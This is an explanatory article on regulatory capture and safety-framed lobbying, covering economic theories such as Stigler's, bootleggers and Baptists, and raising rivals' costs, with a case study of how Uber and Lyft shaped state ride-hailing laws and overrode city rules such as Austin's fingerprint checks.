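# Regulatory capture and safety-framed lobbying in AI: what ride-hailing, transport and online platforms show

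## What does regulatory capture mean, and how can safety be part of it?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why American agencies that Congress had set up to restrain an industry often seemed to end up protecting it. The term now covers laws as well as agency decisions, whether the rules are too weak or keep competitors out.

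Companies tend to be accused of regulatory capture when they change their minds about regulation. Uber and Lyft, the American ride-hailing firms, began carrying passengers in many cities without the licences that taxi law required, and a few years later they were helping to shape the state laws that replaced it. Since 2023, some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have asked governments to regulate their most powerful systems because the systems could be dangerous. Critics, some of them competitors, have accused these developers of wanting rules that only a large firm can afford. Other critics say AI companies want rules too weak to protect anyone, which is also a charge of capture.

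### The public interest, and Stigler's reply

The older explanation of regulation, which economists call the public-interest theory, is that governments step in where markets fail. A factory owner doesn't pay for the smoke that the neighbours breathe, and a passenger can't inspect a taxi's brakes before getting in. A limit on smoke or a yearly brake test can leave most people better off than an unregulated market would. The theory gives a good reason why governments should regulate, but it explains why they do only if officials know what the public interest is and act on it even when someone with money would prefer otherwise.

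In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Governments can coerce people, which no company can lawfully do, and an industry can use that power in four ways: to get cash subsidies, to control who may enter its market, to hold back substitute products (as butter makers would like to do with margarine), and to fix prices.

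Stigler argues that cash is usually not the best of these for an industry, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if existing refiners had not had to split it with every new refiner. Control over entry keeps newcomers out, so existing firms don't have to share the benefit with them. Stigler therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

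Voters put up with these favours mostly because each voter loses so little. If a quota costs a household a few dollars a year, finding out about it isn't worth the effort, while the industry has a fortune at stake. Voters also can't reject the quota by itself, because they choose a representative every few years, on every issue at once. Nobody can build a lasting majority out of scattered people who each object to a different favour. Meanwhile, an industry that doesn't get its favour will work hard to elect someone more obliging.

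Stigler did not think that industries get everything they want from regulation, or that the biggest firms always benefit most. The oil quotas gave the smallest refiners 11.4 percent of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in a market. Still, his claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the industry was too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that his statistics, including a test on state limits for truck weights, could not rule out a public-interest explanation. Later events also counted against the theory. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted extensive environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed.

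Sam Peltzman, a fellow Chicago economist, fixed some of the theory's problems in 1976 with a model in which officials want support from consumers as well as industry, and so give neither side all it asks for. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) also recounts his point that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a big established company can bear the expense much more easily than a small innovator.

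### A test with two parts

Most scholars now use a two-part standard for capture. As Wei, Ezell and colleagues state it for AI in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the outcome must go against the public interest, and it must result from industry influence on policymakers. A company's gain from a rule isn't enough to show capture because, as the economist Roger Noll observed, every regulation moves money from some people to others.

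Suppose a maker of smoke alarms lobbies for a law that requires an alarm in every rented flat. However much the company profits, this isn't capture if the law saves lives at a reasonable cost. Or suppose a city council panics after a fire and bans a safe kind of heater. The ban is bad policy, and makers of other heaters profit from it, but it isn't capture because they had nothing to do with it.

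People have misjudged real cases of both sorts. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which then governed American broadcasting, refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. Existing stations benefited, and later writers treated the decision as a textbook case of capture. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a 2014 book on capture, Moss and Carpenter report that the evidence for this is "essentially zero" and that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. The agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill is a more mixed case. Industry influenced it, but so did voters and elected legislators, who also favoured the industry and had given the agency aims that may have conflicted.

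The opening chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets an even stricter standard, which requires that the industry actively and knowingly push policy away from the public interest. Someone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss admit that this standard will miss some real cases. They think false alarms are the bigger problem at present, and the radio story is a reason to take that problem seriously. Hempling (2014), in *Regulatory Capture*, classes bribery as corruption and excludes it from the definition.

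Capture also comes in degrees. A rule might bring benefits of $100 million a year and cost $60 million, leaving the public $40 million better off. If industry influence reduces that gain by $30 million, the public still gains $10 million, and Carpenter and Moss would call the capture weak. If it reduces the gain by $50 million, the public would be better off with no rule, and the capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare. If they're right, even a well-founded charge of capture is usually a reason to fix a rule rather than repeal it.

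### Rules that shut rivals out, and rules that protect nobody

Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, in which established firms, or incumbents, obtain rules that keep competitors out. For example, three big ferry companies in a harbour might persuade the port authority to make every ferry operator run its own training college, although a shared course would teach crews just as well. The three companies can afford this but a newcomer with one boat can't, so fares stay high.

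In corrosive capture, industry weakens, delays or prevents rules that are in the public interest. The same three companies persuade the port authority to inspect hulls every ten years instead of every year. The companies save money, and passengers travel on boats with undetected cracks.

Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture is probably now much more common. One reason is that much modern regulation covers health, safety or the environment across many industries, and firms mostly want to reduce what it costs them. Corrosive capture may also be easier to organise, because lower costs benefit every company in a trade, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others, which will probably complain. The two kinds also need different remedies. Abolishing the college rule would let new ferries in, but abolishing what is left of hull inspection would remove protections that the companies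 had already weakened.

One law can do both. The port authority could require the colleges and drop the inspections at the same time, and call the result a new safety code.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

That last possibility raises the question of how an industry wins a favour that the public would object to. The best-known answer comes from Bruce Yandle, an economist who joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected regulators not to understand costs and companies to hate expensive rules. Instead, he found that many regulators knew their economics and some companies feared that the reviewers might get the rules removed.

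Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained this with a story about laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the legal competition on Sundays. The two groups could support the same laws without liking each other or even meeting.

The Baptists give the law a public justification, campaign for it openly, and later monitor whether the police enforce it. The bootleggers bring money, some of which goes to politicians. A politician who openly gave bootleggers a Sunday monopoly would lose votes at the next election. The Baptists' support lets the same politician vote for the same law as a defender of public morals, and lets voters feel good about agreeing. The moral argument thus makes the favour less politically risky. Yandle argued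 in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own.

The partners' interests differ over the details of a rule. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers never would, because they want less competition and just as much drinking. Yandle's favourite example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977, which required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers, devices that clean the exhaust, even if the plants burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal, because a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West.

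Sometimes the "bootlegger", the group that profits from a policy, also makes the moral case for it. In 1998, when their subsidy for corn-based fuel was under attack in Congress, American corn growers celebrated Earth Day by advertising the fuel as a way to fight global warming. The subsidy survived. Likewise, when a company argues for a safety rule in its own name, listeners have to judge the argument without a disinterested "Baptist" to vouch for it.

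The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory is easier to illustrate than to test. Bootleggers' profits from a ban on Sunday liquor sales are not evidence about whether Sunday drinking did harm. People predictably misuse the theory by finding a bootlegger and concluding that the Baptists must be wrong. If some of a rule's supporters stand to profit from it, that is a good reason to read the details closely and to ask whether another version would protect people as well without enriching anyone in particular.

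### Safety as an argument in both directions

Yandle's examples mostly concern people who want more regulation, but *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) also applies the theory to a deregulatory period. It finds that the kind of moral argument that wins can vary greatly from one administration to the next. Some writers think the theory explains only demands for more regulation. The Cato Institute's *Does Freedom Need Bootleggers?* argues that freedom gets almost no political support from people who stand to profit by it, which is hard to reconcile with how often industries fight to weaken rules.

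Safety-framed lobbying is lobbying for or against a rule on the stated ground of public safety, whatever the motive. Safety is unusual in that it can support either position. Companies can ask to be regulated for safety's sake, as the ferry companies do when they ask for compulsory colleges. They can also argue that regulation would help less safe rivals win, as the ferry companies do when they warn that yearly inspections would push up their fares and drive passengers onto unlicensed boats with no life jackets.

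Either argument can be correct. If enough passengers would switch to the unlicensed boats, a strict inspection rule could cause more drownings than it prevented. That depends on how much the inspections cost, how dangerous the other boats are, and whether the port authority could inspect those boats too. The case for the colleges depends on whether badly trained crews cause accidents and whether a cheaper course would prevent as many. In AI, the less safe rival is often a foreign developer, and a government can't easily inspect a company in another country.

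The definition deliberately leaves out motive because hardly anyone can check why a company said something, even when anyone can check that it said it. A company may also sincerely believe in a rule that makes it money.

### Lobbying, preemption and super PACs

Lobbying means trying to persuade legislators or officials, usually through paid professionals. It is legal in the United States, where the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. Companies that spend more than a modest amount on federal lobbying must report every quarter how much they spent and which issues and bills they worked on. They don't have to report which side they took, so the records can show that a company lobbied on a safety bill but not whether it wanted the bill to pass.

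Preemption happens when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Congress can override the states, and a state can override its cities. Companies often ask for it, reasonably arguing that fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow. A national standard may set a minimum and let states go further, or it may forbid them to. If state rules are overridden and the national standard is weak or missing, the public loses whatever protection those rules provided. Carpenter and Moss count preemption among the tools of recent deregulation. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for instance, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised.

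A super PAC is a political action committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Federal law forbids a company to give its own money to a candidate for Congress, but since two court decisions in 2010 it has been free to give any amount to a super PAC. The super PAC may not pass the money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, but it can buy advertisements for or against them. These advertisements need not mention the donor's industry. A company that wants a lighter safety rule can therefore fund advertisements about crime or taxes to help defeat a legislator who sponsored a strict one.

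## When does a company gain from a rule that it must also obey?

A company can gain from campaigning for its own regulation if the rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company, even though it must pay for both the lobbying and compliance. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

### Why rivals' costs matter

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared that strategy with predatory pricing, in which a big firm sells cheaply until its rivals give up. The big firm sells more than its rivals, so it loses more money than they do, and it can only hope to earn the money back later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to wait, because rivals with higher costs soon produce less. It can then raise its price or take some of their customers, even if no rival closes. It may also spend very little, since making a standard compulsory costs a firm almost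 nothing if its own product already meets it.

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and many small ones. When a rule makes production more expensive for the small firms, they supply less and the market price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its usual output rises by more than its average cost does.

Suppose a big ferry company competes with dozens of one-boat operators. A new safety rule costs the small operators $1 per passenger, and fares rise by 50 cents. If the rule costs the big company 20 cents per passenger, it makes an extra 30 cents on every ticket. If the rule costs it 60 cents, it makes 10 cents less on every ticket and should oppose the rule.

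How far fares rise depends on the alternatives. If the big company keeps its output the same, the model implies that

price rise = k × (s × a) / (s × a + b)

where k is the increase in the small operators' cost per passenger and s is their share of the market. The other two letters are elasticities: a is the percentage by which the small operators' supply grows when fares rise by 1 percent, and b is the percentage by which the number of passengers falls. If the small operators have half the market, a is 2 and b is 1, fares rise by half of k, which gives the 50 cents above. If there is a bridge nearby, b is large and fares hardly move. They also hardly move if the small operators have only a tiny share of the market, because then the rule affects few of the boats.

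An industry can gain from a rule that costs every firm the same, but only if something keeps newcomers out and customers will keep buying at a higher price. The rule must also raise the cost of serving one extra customer, which determines the price, by more than it raises the average cost.

### A $10 million rule

Many compliance costs don't depend on how much a firm sells. A company may need a safety department, an outside audit and a long report to the government whether it has a thousand customers or a million. With a fixed cost like this, and prices that stay the same, a company gains from a rule if

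m × D > C

where D is the sales that the rule diverts to it from rivals, m is its profit margin on those sales, and C is its own compliance cost.

A rule that costs every firm $10 million a year can force a small entrant to close without making a large incumbent better off. The cost is 20 percent of revenue for an entrant with revenue of $50 million, but 0.1 percent for an incumbent with revenue of $10 billion. At a profit margin of 20 percent, the incumbent needs $50 million in new sales to earn back its $10 million, which is the entrant's whole revenue. Even if the entrant closes and all its customers move to the incumbent, the incumbent only breaks even before lobbying costs.

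A lopsided burden therefore does not by itself show that a big company profits from a rule. Two of the example's assumptions matter a lot, though. The first is the profit margin, which should be the margin on extra sales and can be far above a company's average margin. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) describes the most advanced AI models as very expensive to train and very cheap to run for one more customer. If the incumbent keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar, it needs only $12.5 million in diverted sales to break even on the rule. The second assumption is that prices stay the same. If the entrant had been forcing the incumbent to keep its prices down, a price increase of just 0.1 percent on $10 billion of sales would cover the incumbent's cost of complying.

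Now suppose there are two incumbents of the same size. Each pays $10 million, but they split the entrant's customers, so each gets $25 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Both end up $5 million worse off. With more incumbents, each one's share of the gain shrinks while its cost stays the same.

Lobbying adds a free-rider problem, because a company benefits from a rule whether or not it helped pay for the campaign. If a rule would be worth $3 million to each of two incumbents after compliance costs, and the campaign for it costs $4 million, they would gain $2 million together, but neither would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the other to pay. Two companies can probably agree to split the cost, but forty would find it harder, which is one reason to have a trade association. A company is also more willing to pay for its own lobbyists when it wants a detail that especially suits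 it, such as a technical standard based on its own product.

The incumbent may still gain from stopping an entrant that could grow. If the entrant would eventually take $1 billion a year in sales from the incumbent, the incumbent would lose $200 million a year in profit, and even a one-in-twenty chance of that is an expected loss of $10 million a year. But investors who expect an entrant to grow that large will usually lend it the $10 million it needs to comply. The rule is most likely to stop entrants that investors doubt, many of which were never much of a threat.

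If the rule exempts firms with revenue below $100 million, the entrant pays nothing and keeps its customers, so the incumbent pays $10 million and gains no sales. An incumbent that supports such a rule probably has some other reason. Once the entrant's revenue passes $100 million, it immediately owes 10 percent of its revenue, which is half its profit at a 20 percent margin.

Data on American businesses also show the heaviest burden on mid-sized firms. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated how much of each firm's wage bill goes to compliance work. The share was about 47 percent higher for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms. It was also 18 percent higher than for large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, which lists fixed costs, rules that become stricter with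 size, and uneven enforcement among the possible causes. These are averages over many kinds of rules, so a particular rule can still be hardest on the smallest firms.

An exemption can also favour incumbents. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that a grandfather clause, which excuses existing firms from a new requirement, raises the relative costs of later entrants. The incumbents have no compliance costs to recover through extra sales.

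### When one fewer competitor is worth the cost

In the $10 million example, the entrant had about half a percent of the market. A rule that removes one of only a few serious competitors is worth much more to a company. Hviid and Olczak (2015) showed in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a firm can then profit even if the rule raises its own fixed costs at least as much as its rivals'.

In a hypothetical market, a single firm would earn $36 million before fixed costs. Two firms would earn $16 million each, three would earn $9 million each, and four would earn just under $6 million each. If fixed costs are $6 million per firm, there is room for three firms, each making a profit of $3 million. One of them persuades the government to adopt a rule that raises every firm's fixed costs to $9 million. Now none of the three would make a profit, so one leaves. The other two earn $16 million each,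 pay $9 million, and keep $7 million. Their profit has more than doubled, although their fixed costs have risen by half. Customers have fewer firms to choose from and pay more.

Hviid and Olczak's general condition is that

π(n − 1) − π(n) > π(n) − F

where π(n) is what each of n firms earns before fixed costs, and F is the original fixed cost. In the example, 7 is greater than 3. The condition holds in most standard models of competition among a few firms, because each departure leaves more customers for everyone else and also lets prices rise.

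The model works only if the firm that pushed for the rule stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that its rivals will expect it to stay, because a firm that planned to leave would have little reason to campaign for higher costs. A real company can't be so sure that the strategy will work. Its rivals may have richer owners, or it may end up paying for the rule without any rival leaving. But if it does work, a less efficient firm can sometimes drive out a more efficient one. Hviid and Olczak therefore warn regulators not to assume that a company is public-spirited just because it argues for a rule that will cost it money.

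Firms usually don't profit from a rule that raises the cost of every unit they produce if their own costs go up as much as their rivals'. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, worked out how much less a firm's own cost has to rise in a market with two firms that each choose how much to produce. Adding a dollar to a firm's own unit cost reduces its output twice as much as adding a dollar to its rival's unit cost increases it. If a rule costs the rival $10 a unit, the firm gains if its own cost goes up by less than $5 and loses if it goes up by more, so at most one of the two firms can gain from the rule.

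Foreign competition makes a company less likely to support a rule. In Kennard's model, if a foreign firm sells in the same market and doesn't have to obey the rule, a domestic firm needs a threefold rather than a twofold cost advantage over its one domestic rival to gain from the rule. It can still gain because it may take more from the domestic rival than it loses to the foreign one. So a company that opposes one rule by warning about foreign competitors may have a commercial reason to support another, even if those competitors don't have to obey that one either.

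### Have companies profited from rules in this way?

Xcel Energy, the largest electricity provider in Colorado, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required utilities to use more renewable energy. Voters approved it anyway. Kennard recounts that Xcel soon found the rule was much harder on its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient gas plants. The owners of those plants had been able to sell cheap power because they had already paid off the construction costs. Xcel gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

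Kennard also studied lobbying on a 2009 bill in Congress that would have capped national carbon emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Companies were more likely to lobby for the bill if many of their competitors were in areas that relied on coal for electricity. When this measure of competitors' costs was one standard deviation above average, companies were about 70 percent more likely than usual to lobby for the bill. The carbon intensity of electricity in a company's own area made no significant difference. These are only correlations, and a company's location is a rough guide to its costs, but the results are what one would expect if companies cared about their costs relative to their competitors'.

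Evidence on profits is weaker. *Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985) examines American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978, when workplace-safety and environmental regulation was fairly new. It distinguishes the direct cost of obeying a rule from the indirect benefit of competing with firms that the rule hurts more. A rule may hurt some firms more because they find it harder to comply or because inspectors visit them more often. The workplace-safety agency inspected small and non-union firms more intensively relative to their number of workers, though the difference by size had basically disappeared by 1978.

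Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised firms in the North and Midwest were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of small, non-union firms in the South and West. Their wage results support this fairly well, but their profit results support only part of it. They estimated that regulation reduced profits in an industry with average plant size, union membership and location, and also in industries with the largest plants. They estimated a gain in profits only where unions were very strong or most workers were in the North and Midwest.

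Bartel and Thomas suggest that workers may have received much of the gain, and they admit that their profit data were poor. They had figures only for whole industries, so they had to infer that money moved from small firms to large ones. They also didn't weigh the costs of the rules against the injuries and pollution prevented, so the study can't show regulatory capture. It does give some reason to doubt that size alone makes a company profit from safety rules.

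### Why the same company changes sides

A company that resists regulation when it is young and asks for it ten years later may have been following its interests all along. When its revenue is $50 million, a rule that costs $10 million to obey could ruin it. It has few customers to lose to newcomers, and existing law may favour the firms it wants to replace. If a court shuts it down, its investors lose a modest sum they knew was at risk.

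At $10 billion, the company can easily afford the lawyers and auditors, and may already employ them. It has a large market share that a competitor could take. It also has much to lose from an unfriendly law, so the legal uncertainty that was once an opportunity is now a danger.

A change in technology can have the same effect. *How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) gives the example of England's Factory Act of 1833, which restricted child labour and working hours. Large city textile mills came to support it as they replaced water power with more efficient steam engines. Their smaller, water-powered competitors still depended on children.

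Vormedal and Meckling distinguish between sincere and strategic support. A company gives sincere support to the policy it prefers, and strategic support to a policy it dislikes when it expects something worse otherwise. A company that supports a safety rule purely because the rule makes it money is sincere in this sense.

They apply the distinction to the 2009 carbon bill. Exelon's support was sincere. It produced over 90 percent of its electricity from nuclear power and expected the bill to bring it a net gain worth 36 percent of its operating income. Duke Energy also supported the bill, though it produced nearly 70 percent of its electricity from coal. By 2007 many chief executives thought some kind of federal limit was almost inevitable. The Environmental Protection Agency was preparing to regulate carbon emissions if Congress did not, and states were adopting their own systems. Duke's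 chief executive, Jim Rogers, said that when a parade forms in Washington, one can be trampled by it or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". The big polluters that backed a limit wanted free permits to cover most of their costs, and opposed any proposal to auction permits.

A company that fears a more expensive rule can rationally support a cheaper one, even if no customers change supplier. Suppose it expects a 50 percent chance of a rule that would cost it $40 million a year. The expected cost is $20 million a year, so the company should support a $10 million rule that would prevent the other one. Whether the public loses depends on what the $40 million rule would have achieved. If it would have saved many lives, the company's support for the cheaper rule may be part of corrosive capture.

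A company can also gain from a single national rule that replaces many state rules. If each of fifty states has its own rule and each costs $1 million a year to follow, replacing them with a national rule that costs $10 million a year saves the company $40 million a year. Some of that saving benefits everybody, because filling in fifty forms with the same information makes nobody safer. But the company saves just as much if the national rule is weaker than the state rules. A company that already has to obey a strict rule in one place may instead want that rule extended to other places. When Germany required catalytic converters in the 1980s, German carmakers lobbied for a European rule so that their competitors would have to pay for converters too.

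Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support for a rule to turn back into opposition when the political danger passes, whereas a company that profits from the rule has a reason to keep defending it.

### Other things a rule can be worth

Some benefits of regulation to a company, such as legal certainty, have little to do with its competitors. A company about to spend $1 billion on a plant may fear a one-in-ten chance that a future law will make the plant worthless. That is an expected loss of $100 million, so a clear law that removes the danger is worth having even if it is expensive to follow.

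A law can also limit a company's liability, for example by capping the damages that injured people can claim or by protecting the company from certain lawsuits if it followed an approved procedure. If a company expects to pay $30 million a year in claims and the law halves that amount, it saves $15 million and still gains if the safety rule costs $10 million to follow. The rule may prevent some injuries, but people who are injured anyway bear more of the cost themselves.

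Companies also care about which part of an industry has to comply. An AI developer that sells a general-purpose model might prefer the government to regulate the businesses that adapt the model for hospitals or banks. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare regulating those businesses with regulating the developer. Safety requirements for the adapted models add to the businesses' data-collection costs, while an audit of the original model puts the requirement on its developer. The developer can shift only so much of the cost onto the businesses, because they may refuse to use its model if the requirements are too strict.

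Safety rules can also increase public trust. Passengers who were afraid of small aeroplanes may fly more once they know the government inspects the planes. An honest company may especially want such a rule if customers can't tell its product from a dangerous one. But the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) argues that higher demand usually offsets only part of the cost of a consumer-safety rule, because otherwise producers would mostly have made the improvement without being told to. That argument is less convincing when customers can't check the improvement, since a company then can't easily charge extra for it.

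A company can sometimes get these benefits without a new law. Regulators often depend on companies for technical knowledge, which gives the companies a chance to influence the details of existing rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large technology firms have often used existing regulation to their advantage rather than trying to build new barriers.

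### When politicians make the first move

In the cases described so far, companies ask politicians for favours. The American legal scholar Fred McChesney described the reverse in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987). In what he called rent extraction, politicians threaten to take away some of companies' "rent", the economists' word for profit beyond what a business needs to keep going, and companies give them political support in return for being left alone.

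Suppose a legislator announces a bill that would cost a company $10 million a year. The company would rather spend $2 million on contributions and friendly advertising. If it does, the bill dies in committee, and the legislator can bring it back before the next election. Companies with factories or other investments they can't move are easy targets because they can't escape the law by leaving.

According to an Independent Institute review of McChesney's book *Money for Nothing*, he objected that earlier theories treated politicians as passive brokers who hand out favours to whoever asks, when powerful people with their own interests would surely be more aggressive. He meant his theory to add to them, not replace them, since companies seek favours as well as pay to avoid harm.

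Rent extraction can also solve the free-rider problem. Companies that would never have organised themselves may do so quickly when a bill threatens all of them. McCaffery, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and a co-author argue that legislators sometimes bring such groups together to collect contributions from them. Their main example is the American estate tax, a tax on large inheritances, which Congress repeatedly threatened to repeal or restore for about two decades. A final decision either way would have ended the contributions.

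Rent extraction is hard to tell from ordinary lobbying, because a legislator who proposes an expensive safety rule may believe in it. In both cases, the company spends money and the rule fails to pass. If the rule would have protected people at a reasonable cost, the public loses that protection no matter who started the negotiation. If it was a bad rule that the legislator never meant to pass, the company has paid to prevent a harm, and the public is no worse off.

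## How did Uber and Lyft go from ignoring taxi law to shaping its replacement?

Before Uber, most large American cities issued a fixed number of taxi permits, often called medallions, and set the fares. Permit owners faced little competition, so permits were expensive. According to Thelen's *Regulating Uber* (2018), a New York medallion cost about $1.3 million in 2014. Two years later it was worth around $250,000, because Uber and Lyft had found a way to carry passengers without one.

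Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with a high-end car service. Lyft then introduced a cheaper service in which people without a taxi licence drove passengers in their own cars, and the company only suggested a price. Uber soon offered a similar service, UberX, but set the fares itself. Both companies maintained that taxi law did not apply to them because they made software.

### Entering first and changing the law later

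*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) named this way of doing business. A regulatory entrepreneur chooses a business that needs a change in the law and makes winning that change a large part of its plan. Most corporate lobbying protects a business that is already legal, as American carmakers have long done by fighting fuel-efficiency rules. Uber's plan worked only if taxi law changed or officials stopped enforcing it, and the company had little preference between the two.

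Uber and Lyft began in a legal grey area. Legislators had written the taxi laws before smartphones existed, so a company could argue that the laws were never meant to cover an app. How long it would take to disprove that argument mattered more than whether it was right. Uber reportedly ignored an order from San Francisco's transit regulators to stop operating. Lyft went ahead with its New York launch in 2014 although, according to the state attorney general's office, three agencies had told it to stop.

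Uber treated fines as a cost of doing business. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report by two American labour-advocacy groups, describes how Pennsylvania's utilities commission sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations but settled for $3.5 million, less than $30 per violation. Uber also used a program called Greyball to identify public officials who might be trying to catch its drivers, and to refuse them rides. The city of Portland, Oregon, found that Uber had tagged 16 officials' accounts and turned down 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in 16 days.

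Meanwhile, the companies tried to grow "too big to ban". In San Francisco and Los Angeles, Uber cut fares by 25 percent and covered the difference for its drivers. On a $20 ride, a driver would have kept $16 after Uber's usual 20 percent commission. After the cut, the passenger paid $15, so Uber lost a dollar if the driver still got $16. That loss may have been easier to justify because each new customer was also someone who would complain to a politician if the service disappeared.

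Uber made it easy for its users to complain to officials. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, the company sent users the contact details of the official responsible, and hundreds emailed him within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave the drivers alone. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of Uber cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride and linked to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan.

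George Stigler argued that industries win favours from government because each member of the public loses too little to bother objecting. Taxi owners had benefited from this for decades. Uber's campaigns reduced the effort of objecting to a few taps on a phone, and Barry and Pollman think regulatory entrepreneurs can help get rid of inefficient laws this way. But the company still chose what its users objected to and when. A council member in Galveston, Texas, complained that Uber had told everyone who contacted the company that the city had banned it, when the city had only passed an ordinance to regulate it.

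Safety arguments also helped Uber. In July 2014 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, wrote a newspaper column about drunk driving with Jan Withers of Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Withers would be a Baptist in Bruce Yandle's story about bootleggers and Baptists. Thelen read 631 newspaper articles about Uber from the United States, Germany and Sweden. Only the American coverage had a significant number of safety articles suggesting that Uber made people safer, for instance by keeping drunk drivers off the road.

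### California invents a category

In September 2013 the California Public Utilities Commission adopted the first American rules written for these companies, which it called transportation network companies, or TNCs. A TNC had to get a state permit, train its drivers, check their criminal records, have their cars inspected, and carry insurance of up to $1 million per incident. It did not need taxi permits, and the state did not limit the number of cars.

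The companies had good reason to like this. Strangers would not get into each other's cars without some assurance, so Uber had already adopted its own driver checks and vehicle requirements. Regulators generally thought those measures inadequate, and the new rules required more. But a company that already checks its drivers loses much less from a law that requires checks than from one that limits how many drivers it can have.

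Other states followed quickly. By the start of 2018, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed some kind of law about TNCs. Some covered only car insurance, after the companies and the main insurers reached an agreement in 2015, but many covered much more.

### Overruling the cities

Borkholder and colleagues count 41 states whose TNC laws took away some or all of the power of cities to set their own standards, including states where the law does this only by implication. That is a large number for an industry that hardly existed five years earlier, and nearly four times the number of states that had stopped cities from raising the minimum wage over the same period.

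The companies argued publicly that a patchwork of city rules is expensive to follow. Borkholder and colleagues reply that an app that can change its prices every three minutes can surely handle different rules in different towns. This somewhat understates the difficulty, because changing a price is easier than giving every driver a separate background check for each suburb, and many rides cross a city boundary. A statewide minimum that cities could add to would have solved only part of this problem.

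But the companies also had less advertised reasons to prefer state law. City officials had regulated taxis for decades, and knew the taxi owners, drivers and disability groups who opposed special treatment for Uber. State legislators mostly knew less about the business. State law also largely determines whether a driver is an employee, and by one estimate treating drivers as employees would have added 30 percent to the companies' operating costs. Alaska's labour department told Uber in 2015 that it could not operate there without paying for workers' compensation. Two years later the legislature passed a law that classified the drivers as non-employees. Half the states had similar provisions by 2018.

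Uber had 370 registered lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. Together, Uber and Lyft had more lobbyists than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. Emails show that Uber wrote or helped write the first drafts of bills in Oregon and Ohio, and in Florida the sponsoring senator's staff called the text "our Uber language". This is strong evidence of influence, though a legislator may copy a company's draft because it is good.

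The tactic may now have reached Congress. Truthout's *This Transportation Bill Provision Could Shield Uber and Lyft From Lawsuits* describes a clause in a federal transportation bill that would classify ride-hailing apps as "digital networks" and override any state rule that makes them common carriers. Common carriers, such as bus companies, are legally liable to their passengers. The clause has exceptions for crimes and gross misconduct. If it went against the public interest, it would be closer to corrosive capture, because it would save the companies money without keeping any competitor out.

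### Fingerprints in Austin

Uber and Lyft began operating illegally in Austin, Texas, in the first half of 2014. The city council legalised them that autumn while it worked on permanent rules. The final ordinance treated them much like taxis and required drivers to undergo fingerprint background checks. Uber had campaigned against the council member in charge by adding an option to its app that carried her name and offered customers a horse and buggy.

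The two companies then spent $8.6 million, about $200 for each vote they received, on a ballot measure to replace the ordinance. They lost, and two days later, on 9 May 2016, they stopped operating in the city.

A year later the Texas legislature overruled Austin and several other cities. Uber had 26 lobbyists working on the bill. Uber and Lyft reported spending at most $2.3 million on lobbying in Texas in the first half of 2017, in addition to their spending there in earlier years. The table shows the changes Borkholder and colleagues found.

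| Requirement | Austin | Houston | Texas law of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | No |
| City permit for each driver | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond the state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
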